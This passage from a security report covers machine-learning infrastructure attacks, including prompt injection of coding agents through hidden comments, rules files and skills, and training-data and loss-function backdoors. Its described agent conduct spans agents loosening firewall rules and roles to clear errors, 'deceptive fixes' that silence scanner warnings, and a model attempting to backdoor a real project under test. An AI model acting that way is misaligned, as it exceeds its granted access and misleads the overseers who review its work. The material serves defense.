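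Cloud roles are sets of permissions a provider attaches to a program. People make them too broad as well. A survey cited in *TerraProbe* (2026) found that 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it examined granted administrator rights by default. AI tools had plenty of such examples to learn from, as they did with the live keys in Kaggle notebooks.

### From an open tracker to the customer photographs

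Suppose the shop asks an agent to set up MLflow to record its training runs and store the finished models. The agent puts the tracking server in a container, can't connect to it, and changes the server's listening address to 0.0.0.0. It also adds a firewall rule that allows connections from anywhere. MLflow doesn't require a login by default, so the employee's laptop connects immediately and the task looks finished.

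| Step | What happens | Setting that allows it | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider opens the tracker | Firewall admits every address | **Admit only the shop's private network: the chain breaks here** |
| 2 | The outsider replaces the stored classifier | No login, and the tracker can write to the model bucket | Require a login and restrict who can write |
| 3 | The serving job loads the replacement | The job accepts whatever file is stored | Check the file against a checksum kept elsewhere |
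| 4 | Code in the replacement copies the customer photographs | The job's role can read all storage | Let the role read only the model folder |

In step 2, the outsider needs no password for the bucket because MLflow's server normally uses its own credentials to pass files between its users and the storage. MLflow's documentation warns that this gives users access to every stored file the server can reach. In step 3, loading the classifier runs the outsider's command because the classifier is in a pickle-based format. The command requests the serving job's credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address that gives programs temporary credentials. The agent had given this job full storage access after an "access denied" error, although the job needed only one folder.

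Changing the firewall rule would have stopped this outsider before any of that happened. The narrower role is still worth having because it would protect the photographs from someone who reached the tracker another way. That person could, however, alter the classifier.

MLflow's option for allowed hosts checks the host name in a request, which prevents some attacks through a user's browser, but it doesn't identify the caller, so it would not replace the firewall rule. A login identifies the caller, but MLflow's logins have also had flaws. CrowdSec recorded attacks in 2026 that bypassed the login on servers running version 3.9 or earlier in one common set-up. CrowdSec also advises replacing the default credentials in MLflow's login settings. A separate flaw let users overwrite other users' model files, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2651*.

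Real attackers have also found a way to get the credentials without replacing a model. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* describes a flaw in the default tracking server that left the interface for webhooks (automatic messages to other web services) open without a login. Attackers used it to make the server contact the metadata service and return the response. The attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw. Arghire doesn't say who configured the affected servers, so the article gives no evidence about AI tools.

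### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python work, such as training, across many machines. Its Jobs interface runs submitted commands on the cluster, and for years it did so without checking who sent them. *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), by Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo Security, describes how attackers exploited this.

The attackers searched the internet for Ray dashboards and submitted a harmless job to each one. If the job contacted a server they controlled, they knew the cluster would run their commands. They then used Ray's scheduler to start programs on every machine in the cluster. Most programs mined cryptocurrency, and the attackers limited some to about 60% of the processors to avoid attention.

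The clusters also held valuable data. On one, the attackers took the administrator password for a production database from a job's environment variables and configuration files. Moving a password out of the source code keeps it out of the repository, but code running inside the job can still read it. Another server had a shared drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimated that renting one compromised cluster would cost more than $3 million a year.

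Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it first reported attacks on them in March 2024. The count includes some decoys that researchers set up, and Oligo confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers' scripts looked AI-generated, but there is no evidence that AI tools wrote the settings that exposed the servers.

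Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability. In their view, running submitted code is Ray's purpose, and users must keep the cluster on a tightly controlled network. The design is coherent, but it relies on everything else on that network being trustworthy. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a security test in which that assumption failed on another machine learning platform. With only a free trial account, the testers deployed a model that fetched and ran their code, and the model's container could reach the provider's internal services. An unprotected Ray cluster on such a network would be open to anyone with a trial account.

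Ray later introduced a login based on a shared token in version 2.52, but left it turned off. VulnCheck classed this as an insecure default with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Ray's documentation says the login is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Version 2.59 still has a gap, because the usual command for starting a cluster's main machine only prints a warning if no token exists.

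Under the new default, a second machine can't join a protected cluster until it has the token and the right setting. An agent could resolve the resulting error by distributing the token, or it could get the cluster working immediately by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every machine. Nobody has measured how often agents disable authentication, but it is a quick way to remove an error, like turning off PyTorch's restricted loader. Even a correctly distributed token needs an encrypted connection, because Ray otherwise sends it as readable text.

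### Message-passing code copied between inference servers

Large models often run as several processes that exchange messages over a network. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack received such messages with `recv_pyobj`, a function in the ZeroMQ messaging library that passes whatever arrives to pickle. The connection required no login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server by sending a message, without first planting a model file.

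Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly the same code in several other inference servers:

| Software | Vulnerability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
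| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |

As far as the evidence shows, people copied the vulnerable code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects for its server. Oligo says that tools such as ChatGPT also repeat common examples, but it traces none of these flaws to an AI tool. AI agents might well spread such code further, as they did with matching flaws in the ETH Zurich experiment.

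Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers. An open connection isn't necessarily exploitable, because the program behind it may not use pickle. A small classifier like the shop's can run in one process, so it doesn't need this kind of messaging.

### Build workflows that run a stranger's text

A GitHub Actions workflow is a file of commands that GitHub runs when something happens in the repository, such as a new pull request. If a workflow inserts a pull request's title directly into a shell command, GitHub fills in the title before the shell reads the command, so the shell also runs any command hidden in the title. Storing the title in an environment variable and quoting that variable in the command makes the shell treat the title as plain text.

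The damage depends on which trigger started the workflow. When a stranger opens a pull request, a workflow started by the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, can't access the project's secrets. A workflow started by `pull_request_target` runs with the project's own permissions. Developers are tempted to use it because it lets a job label or comment on a stranger's pull request, which fails under `pull_request`.

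Both mistakes occurred in Nx, a build tool for JavaScript. On 21 August 2025 its maintainers added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. The change was labelled "Generated with Claude Code", and Xebia concludes that nobody involved knew the danger. The maintainers removed the workflow from the main branch almost immediately after learning of the flaw, but an attacker opened a pull request against an old branch that still contained it, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker stole the token for publishing packages, and malicious versions of Nx appeared on 26 August.

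The Nx attack is the clearest known case of an attacker exploiting AI-written configuration, although Nx is not machine learning software and the label doesn't show what the maintainers asked the AI to write. If a similar workflow at the shop had access to the credentials for the weekly retraining job, a stranger could steal them by opening a pull request with a malicious title.

GitHub and the Nx team have both made a repeat less likely. According to the blog Security Horror (2026), GitHub has taken `pull_request_target` workflows only from a project's default branch since December 2025, so vulnerable versions left on old branches no longer run. Nx replaced its stored publishing token with npm's Trusted Publishers system, according to Socket. Neither change fixes a workflow on the default branch that inserts untrusted text into a command. PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, had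 a workflow that did this with the text of public bug reports. GitHub Security Lab reported it in August 2025, and the fix came four months later.

Measurements of how often AI tools make this mistake come from older models that don't resemble current agents. Zhang, Cherupattamoolayil and colleagues (2024), in *On the effectiveness of Large Language Models for GitHub Workflows*, found that GPT-3.5 and two open models could write workflows with this kind of flaw and were ineffective at repairing defective ones. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, examined 8,031 pull requests by newer agents. Build configuration made up 3.25% of their changes, and nearly all of it was for GitHub Actions. Builds succeeded about as often after these changes (75.6%) as after others (74.9%). But the study didn't measure security, and a vulnerable workflow like the one in Nx can succeed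 on every legitimate pull request.

### Tests of AI-written infrastructure code

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares cloud infrastructure code written by AI models with templates written by people. Shaw had 12 configurations of AI models write code for 100 tasks, then ran three scanners on the 1,196 resulting files and 634 human-written templates. Shaw divided each file's scanner findings by its number of resources, such as servers, buckets or roles, and compared files of similar size.

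The AI-written files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written ones, depending on the model. The ratio was highest, at 4.9, in files with a single resource and fell to 1.4 in files with twenty or more, where the difference was no longer statistically significant. People probably read a five-line bucket definition less carefully than a large design, so the files with the highest ratio may get the least review.

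These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, partly because 52 of the 100 requests, by Shaw's own classification, asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port. Without those requests, every model still did worse than the human templates, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.9. Only 15 requests said nothing about security, and their average ratio was 4.0 or 2.5, depending on who classified the requests. The study therefore doesn't precisely measure how insecure the models' unprompted choices are.

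Shaw's program also undercounted resources in two file formats, which inflated the number of findings per resource for those formats. It counted about one resource per AI-written file in them, and files with a count of one fall in the group with the largest gap, so the figure of 4.9 is probably too high.

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, varied the amount of detail about security in the request. They gave seven models 17 tasks involving Amazon's storage, encryption keys and private networks. The table shows how many files passed the scanner Trivy with no finding of medium severity or higher. Each cell represents 170 attempts, some of which produced invalid files that could not pass. The paper labels the first model Claude Opus 4, but the paper's technical details identify it as Opus 4.5.

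| Model | Security not mentioned | General security guidance | Exact scanner rules listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 105 | 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 |

A few sentences of general guidance improved results substantially. Listing the exact rules helped Claude further but hurt GPT-5.4, which wrote more elaborate encryption and logging that Trivy couldn't fully resolve. The four small open models almost never passed with any of the prompts.

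The tasks cover the shop's bucket and network, but neither study included an experiment tracker, a Ray cluster or a complete training system. Both studies also tested models older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

### What checkers and templates can do

A configuration checker compares each file with a list of rules and can find a public firewall rule or an unencrypted bucket in seconds. Deciding which findings matter is harder. In the test by Vargas and colleagues, only 31 of Claude's 134 valid files passed Checkov, a stricter scanner, even when the request included the exact rules. The two most common failures across the models were missing event notifications and no copy of the data in a second region, neither of which gives outsiders access to the bucket. In Shaw's data, only 18% of the findings with a severity rating were high or critical.

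If every finding blocks a release, people will start turning checks off. The shop would do better to block releases only for the few settings that directly expose it, including public firewall rules, roles with full storage access and keys stored in files, and to treat other findings as advice.

Agents can use a checker's output to repair their own files. After one round of feedback, GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 18% to 61%. But a repair can remove the warning without making the system trustworthy, which *TerraProbe* calls a deceptive fix. Someone still has to compare what the infrastructure allows before and after the repair.

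Checkers also have little information about what a program needs. A rule can reject full access to everything, but it can't determine whether the serving job should read the photographs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents PrivLess, which addresses this for serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. PrivLess finds the cloud services that the source code calls, works out the permissions those calls require, and reports any others that the role grants. It would suit the shop's serving job, but its results on ordinary web services don't show how well it would handle training code.

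Secure templates remove the need for some of these decisions by supplying settings that already work. Vultr's guide to deploying MLflow includes a login, a list of allowed hosts and a port that other machines can't reach directly. For Ray, Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform goes further by enforcing network isolation and authentication. Enforcement matters because, when a connection fails, an agent can edit a template as easily as any other file.

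Showing a model a good example seems to achieve little. When Vargas and colleagues added one secure configuration to the request, the number of files that passed the scanners barely changed. The example also made the larger models' files less likely to pass Terraform's trial run, mainly because the models copied its use of variables without giving them values. A fixed template in which the agent only fills in values should avoid that problem, but the study didn't test one.

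The checker can itself expose credentials, since it often runs inside a build workflow that holds them. In March 2026 attackers took over 75 of the 76 version labels of the GitHub action that runs Trivy, and stole secrets from pipelines that used it. Security Horror traces that month's malicious LiteLLM releases to the stolen credentials. As with downloaded models, workflows can avoid this risk by requesting one exact revision instead of a label. Since August 2025, GitHub has let organisations reject workflows that don't. The shop can also run its checker in a separate job with no cloud credentials, because reading configuration files doesn't require any.

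## Attackers who steer or tamper with the coding tool

The attacker in the Nx case had to find an existing flaw in the project's build workflow. Other attackers try to make the coding tool write a flaw, or try to use the tool's access to the machine. The easiest way is to publish text that the tool will read.

### Why an LLM can mistake data for instructions

A coding agent's LLM receives one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it works with. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the sequence at the start of a task as

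I₀ = P_system ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

P_system stands for the supplier's standing instructions, P_sr for any rules and skills the user has installed, and P_user for the user's request. ⊕ means that one text follows another. The agent then appends every file it opens and the output of every command it runs, and the LLM predicts what comes next from the whole sequence.

Suppliers mark where each part of the LLM's input begins and train the LLM to give the user's request more weight than the contents of a file. This makes the LLM tend to favor the user's request, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Nakibly and Babo (2026) write in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the LLM has no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data. Ordinary software often has one. For example, quoting a variable in a shell script keeps the shell from running a pull request's title as a command.

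The agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. If the shop's employee asks it to install the university group's packaging classifier, it should follow the installation steps in the README. If an attacker adds a command to those steps, it will look much like the others. To reject it, the LLM has to judge whether the command serves the user, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### Where planted text can sit

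A machine learning project gives an attacker many places to put such text, because so much of the project comes from other people.

| Place | Who can write there | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| README or model description | The owner, or whoever takes over the owner's account | When a user asks it to install or adapt the project |
| Notebook | Whoever shares it, in text cells or saved outputs | When a user asks it to reuse the experiment |
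| Dataset description | Whoever uploads the dataset | When it writes the code that loads the data |
| Issue or pull request | Anyone with a GitHub account | When it sorts bug reports or reviews changes |
| Rules file | Anyone whose changes the project accepts | At the start of a session |
| Shared skill | Whoever publishes the skill | When a task calls for the skill |

The text can also be invisible to people. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, a type of note in a web page's source, but an agent that receives the raw file gets them. Nakibly and Babo searched about 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and READMEs for hidden text aimed at AI tools. They found 2,281 examples in issues, pull requests and comments, of which 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. They found another four attacks in READMEs.

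One of the README attacks was in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a project for training models that handle images and text. The README contained hidden instructions for any coding agent to download the files, start a container and run the whole training sequence without asking the user first. The maintainers may have meant this as a convenience, but an agent that followed the instructions would have run a stranger's code and started an expensive job.

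The attacks in issues and pull requests had clearer motives. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal credentials. In July 2026, for example, somebody reported an ordinary-looking bug to the project behind Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The attacker used a hidden comment to instruct the project's agent for finding duplicate reports to copy its GitHub access token to a place where a later step might publish it. The comment correctly named one of the agent's tools, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow files.

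Another attacker wanted a flaw in the code of a small Discord bot, whose owner has a coding agent build features that users request. The attacker requested a new command that would also give them a million points whenever anyone used it, and asked the agent to hide this from reviewers. An attacker could similarly ask the shop's agent for a harmless-looking change to the training code.

The census count is a minimum for GitHub because it includes only hidden text, and attackers can also put instructions in visible text. The census didn't cover notebooks, dataset descriptions or model hubs.

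A program can remove HTML comments before the agent reads the text. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. With the comments removed, no model carried out any. Removing comments leaves visible text untouched, however, and it also deletes the messages that projects increasingly hide in comments for their own agents, for instance to claim a task so that no other agent starts it. Such messages made up two-thirds of the 2,281 examples.

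Those messages create another risk because anyone who can comment can type one. Nakibly and Babo found 47 messages, in ten projects, that recorded an approval or a skipped check. They saw no attacker imitating a project's real messages, and didn't test whether the projects' agents would detect a fake. Ordinary code could check who posted a message before passing it to the LLM. This check would stop strangers but not someone with a maintainer's stolen password.

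Filters that look for malicious text produce many false alarms because attacks are so rare. Nakibly and Babo used an LLM to classify suspicious passages, and after they had removed text copied from templates, it labelled 1,019 as attacks. The researchers confirmed 43 attacks by hand, 32 from this group and 11 that the LLM had put in a milder category. A search for typical phrases also returned mostly false alarms (116 of 123 results), many from people discussing prompt injection.

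### Success rates on current agents

Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker has already altered a repository. They took 20 real projects and added malicious code that would send a secret to an outside server. They put the code in the configuration file, the tests, or a separate script that one of those files started. Then they gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four common tasks. This is a little different from prompt injection because the agent only has to run the altered file while doing its task, rather than follow a written instruction.

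*CARI* (2026) tested injections that reach the agent while it runs a program. These attacks matter for training because an agent that watches a training job reads the job's output for hours.

Suppliers also test their own models and report much lower rates. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside organisation. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate for attacks on coding tasks in its summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

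| Test | Agent or model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Altered repository, user asks to run the tests | 45.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Altered repository, user asks to install the project | 24.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Altered repository, user asks for a new feature | 14.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Altered repository, user asks for a bug fix | 8.6% |
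| *CARI* | Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | Injection while a program runs | 61.3% |
| *CARI* | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Injection while a program runs | 58.7% |
| Digital Applied | Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks that adapt to the model, coding tasks | 2.09% |
| Digital Applied | Anthropic's June 2026 models | Attacks that adapt to the model, coding tasks | 0.41% |

The rates differ so much partly because the experiments measure different things. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, an agent that does exactly what the user asks can still fail, because running the test suite means running the attacker's code. Fixing a bug involves reading more code and running less of it, which probably explains the lower rate. Running the test suite was also the riskiest task for Codex with GPT-5.5 and for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. None of the models with high rates is among the strongest of late 2026, so the newest agents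 may well do better.

A very low rate can still be too high if the attacker can try many times. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰, or about 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, because when one version of an attack fails against a model, similar versions will often fail too. But an attacker can plant the same text in hundreds of places with almost no effort.

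In the *CARI* tests, success also depended on the attacker's goal. Attempts to collect the machine's IP address or clear the agent's history worked every time, and attempts to install an untrusted package worked at least 93% of the time. Attempts to add a login key or change file permissions always failed on Codex and Claude Code. These attacks used openly suspicious commands and paths, so the agents may have reacted to the wording rather than the danger. The package result is the most worrying for the shop, because every training project installs packages and a request for one more raises no suspicion.

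Zhu and colleagues gave the agent safety rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent then warned its user more often, but the attacks' success rate did not fall significantly. In many cases the warning came after the code had run. The wording of the request had a small effect, with very short, vague requests cutting the odds of a successful attack by 29%. Zhu and colleagues give conflicting explanations for this. They say in one place that the agent did less work, and in another that it explored more and came across the altered file.

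The shop can protect itself further by running an unfamiliar project's tests on a machine that holds no credentials. The malicious code would still run, but it would have little to steal.

### An instruction file aimed at Codex

Coding agents look for rules files, which contain a project's standing instructions, such as which test command to use. Codex reads one called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. The agent treats the whole file as instructions, so an attacker who can place such a file doesn't have to disguise a command as data.

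In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, its software had blocked Codex from installing a known malicious package, and its staff traced the command to the file. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes the file as looking like ordinary engineering guidelines but containing instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to a server of the attacker's choice, and then install the package.

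Nobody knows how the file got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking anything. Browsers have allowed this for years, and it did little harm because operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it. They don't require this approval for text files such as AGENTS.md, which Codex follows only in folders it trusts. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

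Forever Security repeated the attack on an isolated machine. Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of those tests, Claude Code changed its settings to send its login token to the researchers' server. Nobody has found this second file on a real customer's computer.

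The company sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in making the danger look large. It reports that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, but its customers may not be typical. At the shop, the attack could happen when the employee downloads an archive of box photographs, starts an agent in the Downloads folder and asks it to unpack and sort them. If a website has left an AGENTS.md file there, the agent reads it before handling the photographs.

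Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since the agent is supposed to follow the file. That seems too generous, because an agent could refuse to take instructions from the Downloads folder or ask before changing its own settings. Users can protect themselves now by moving downloaded files into a new folder and starting the agent there. This doesn't help with a cloned repository, which may contain its own rules file, often for a good reason.

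Malicious rules files in repositories can also change the code that an agent writes. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies files that make an agent import an attacker's package instead of the intended one. It separately measures how often the agent imports the package and how often the finished program also runs and triggers the malicious behaviour, which is the only outcome that harms the user. Nakibly and Babo cite earlier work in which poisoned rules files took control of AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts.

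A team can require a review of every change to a rules file, as it would for code. The reviewer should read the raw file, because the displayed version leaves out hidden comments. Even then, a bad rule such as "Load older models without restrictions" can look like sensible advice about compatibility.

### Skills that turned malicious later

A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent uses to do a particular job, such as retraining an image classifier. Users install skills from public registries, much as they install libraries.

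TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had gathered many installs, when the attackers added instructions to collect and send out cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that isn't a count of people, and Zenity Labs couldn't say how many users lost anything.

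Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity Labs identified, but anyone who had installed one has to delete it by hand. A user who read the original version carefully would have found nothing wrong. The shop can copy a skill into its own repository and use that copy, which the publisher can't change. As with a fixed model revision, this gives no protection if the skill was malicious from the start.

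### Tampered accounts and browsers

An attacker who controls the user's account or browser can act without waiting for the tool to read a particular file. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) built two such attacks against people who use ChatGPT to write code.

The first attack changes Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting that adds saved text to every request. An attacker can do this with a stolen password and, usually, access to the victim's email account. When Ryu and colleagues checked in June 2025, ChatGPT sent no notice of the change, and users could see the text only by opening the settings.

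A test of attacks on GPT-4o covered 13 CWE classes of flaw. For three of them, including unrestricted file uploads, the model wrote the flaw without any tampering, so an attacker would have gained nothing. For several others, such as using weak encryption keys and logging secrets, a plain instruction was enough. GPT-4o refused a direct instruction to build unsafe database queries, but it used a function the attacker supplied for cleaning the input, which removed the wrong character and left the query open to attack. The model sometimes warned the user in its explanation, but further instructions could suppress the warning or give the flaw a meaningless name.

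The second attack uses a malicious browser extension. When the user sends a request to ChatGPT, the extension also sends it to a small LLM that the attacker runs, with an instruction to include a flaw. ChatGPT's answer appears on the screen unchanged, but when the user clicks the copy button, the extension puts the attacker's version on the clipboard. Better safeguards in ChatGPT can't prevent this, because ChatGPT didn't write the code that the user pastes. The extension leaves ChatGPT's code unchanged when an answer contains several pieces of code in the same language.

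Ryu and colleagues then watched 21 people use ChatGPT for two short Python tasks, one involving a database and the other encryption. The participants didn't know about the attack.

| Attack | Participants | Submitted both flaws | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Instructions | 8 | 7 | 53% to 98% |
| Browser extension | 13 | 10 | 50% to 92% |

The groups are so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly everyone, based on intervals calculated here with Wilson's method. Most participants were graduate students with security training, who might do better than other users. But they were solving a set exercise in about half an hour, with no colleagues to review the result and nothing at stake. All 21 were under attack, so the study can't show how many would have submitted similar flaws from an untampered ChatGPT.

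Only two people noticed anything odd. One of them submitted clean code, but thought an earlier participant's text was still on the clipboard. Afterwards, 13 of the 21 said they had rarely or never considered that code from ChatGPT might be malicious. Those who had considered it tended to miss fewer flaws, though the evidence is borderline.

The browser attack would also work well for insecure deserialization, though it isn't among the 13 classes. If the shop's employee copied a line that loads a model with `weights_only=True`, the extension could change `True` to `False` in the pasted code. The program would still work, and few people compare pasted code with the original.

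Providers can protect the account by requiring a physical security key for changes to Custom Instructions, sending an email when they change, or showing them beside the chat. These measures don't stop the browser extension. A company can limit which extensions its staff install, although attackers have also taken over extensions that were already popular and trusted. Ryu and colleagues expect tools built into an editor to be more dangerous, since users accept long passages with one keystroke, but they didn't test any. A coding agent avoids the clipboard by writing straight to the file, but it has its own settings and add-ons, and an attacker reached one of these in October 2026.

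### The altered Claude Code extension

Developers can install Anthropic's Claude Code in the Cursor editor as an extension from Cursor's marketplace. For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace delivered a version that an attacker had altered. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, reports that at most 5,000 people may have received the altered version.

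Cursor had kept records of coding agent sessions, which it was allowed to use for training models, in a storage bucket that it shared with another company, Fireworks. Fireworks exposed the access key, and the attacker copied the records, some of which still contained working credentials. The attacker used these to enter several of Cursor's internal tools and found more credentials there. One of those gave access to the cache from which the marketplace delivers extensions, and the attacker placed the altered copies in it.

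Cursor had removed most credentials from the records, but some remained, exposing fewer than 0.01% of its customers. Logs of agent sessions are likely to contain secrets, because an agent's commands and their output often include them. A team that trains a model on such logs should guard them as carefully as it guards passwords.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the altered extension sent the attacker the user's name, the names of environment variables and other details of the machine. It also added a login key for the attacker and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. This last step failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, but warned that uninstalling the extension might leave other malicious scripts running.

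Cursor describes no attempt to change the code that Claude Code wrote. But an extension in that position can probably read and edit the user's source files, so a more patient attacker could have used it to add flaws to many projects.

Users had little chance of noticing the change, because the altered version appeared under Anthropic's name in the usual place and Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off. The attack did not involve Anthropic's own systems. Waiting a day before accepting updates would have avoided both this version and the hijacked Python packages. The marketplace could probably have caught the change by automatically comparing the extension with the original in Open VSX, the public registry it takes its extensions from, which never contained the malware. That check fails if the attacker gets into the publisher's own release process, as happened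 to LiteLLM.

### Code models poisoned during training

An attacker can also try to change what the LLM has learned, which takes longer but requires no access to the victim's computer.

An LLM learns which code is likely in a given context, so an attacker can target only one context. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 files that load a model, 2,000 of them without restrictions. In 100 of the 10,000 files, a line at the top imports a certain library for packaging images. The attacker publishes 300 more files that have the same import and load models without restrictions.

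| Files in the training set | Unrestricted loading before | Unrestricted loading after |
|---|---|---|
| With the import | 20 of 100 (20%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Without the import | 1,980 of 9,900 (20%) | 1,980 of 9,900 (20%) |

An LLM that reproduced these frequencies exactly would suggest the dangerous line four times out of five in a file with the import, and no more often than before in any other file. Real LLMs don't match frequencies this closely, especially after further training. But the example shows why ordinary tests can miss the attack, since the model looks normal unless a tester uses the import.

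In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster and colleagues taught two code-completion models to suggest a weak type of encryption, and could limit the effect to files from a chosen project or developer. One attack added files to the training data, and the other gave a finished model extra training.

Their planted files contained the insecure code openly, so a supplier could look for it before training. Later researchers removed that weakness with TrojanPuzzle, an attack presented at a security conference in 2024. In each planted file, a random word replaces the most suspicious word of the insecure code, and the same random word appears earlier in the file. The model learns to copy the word from one place to the other. If a user's file has the suspicious word in the earlier place, the model completes the insecure code, even though no planted file contained all of it. The attack works only when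 that word is already in the user's file, and the experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in every model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but creating a backdoor in it took no more planted documents. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large LLM would mean millions of documents.

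The backdoor simply made the model produce meaningless text when a certain phrase appeared in the input. That is much easier than making a model write a working program with one exploitable flaw, in the right place and only for the right user. The experiment did not test insecure code, and Anthropic said at the time that it was unclear whether the result would hold for such code or for larger models. The main measurements also came before the later training that turns an LLM into a coding tool, and that training might weaken a backdoor. Still, the finding casts doubt on the common reassurance that the size of the training data protects a model.

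Ryu and colleagues point out that poisoning is less flexible than their own attacks. The attacker has to choose the flaw before training and can't change it afterwards, and the supplier may remove the planted files. An attacker can avoid some of these problems by fine-tuning an existing open-weight model and publishing it on a model hub as an improved coding model. In Livshits's example, a small model learned to write safer code from security fixes. The same examples could teach a model to write less safe code, which suggests that this attack would be feasible.

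A team that runs its own coding model can download it from the original developer and pin it to a specific revision. This rules out a copy altered by a third party, but not poisoned data in the original training. Users of a hosted model can't inspect it. They could have a second supplier's model review the code, but if both models were trained on the same poisoned files, both may have learned to treat the flaw as normal.

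A model can also try to plant harmful code without an outside attacker. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports such an attempt during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model was running without its supplier's cybersecurity safeguards, and the attempt failed after a bystander read the code and warned the project.

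## Training code altered to put a backdoor in the model or leak its data

An attacker who can change a shop's training code can put a backdoor in the model without adding a vulnerability to the code itself. A few altered lines can train a classifier to label any parcel with a blue sticker "damaged", even if the program opens no network connection, loads no pickle file and contains no password. Static analysis has little to detect, because the altered lines only do arithmetic on images and labels. Isolating the training machine doesn't help much either, because the shop itself copies the finished model out of it.

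Researchers have demonstrated such edits in several parts of the training code. Most of the experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used small image classifiers. They are weak evidence about today's largest models, but the shop's classifier is much like those tested.

### The loss calculation

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of its error, so whoever writes the code that calculates the loss can change what the model learns. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only this calculation to insert a backdoor. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model.

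While the model trains, the altered code copies some of the images, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's label. It then returns a combined loss:

ℓ_blind = α₀ℓ_m + α₁ℓ_m* + α₂ℓ_ev

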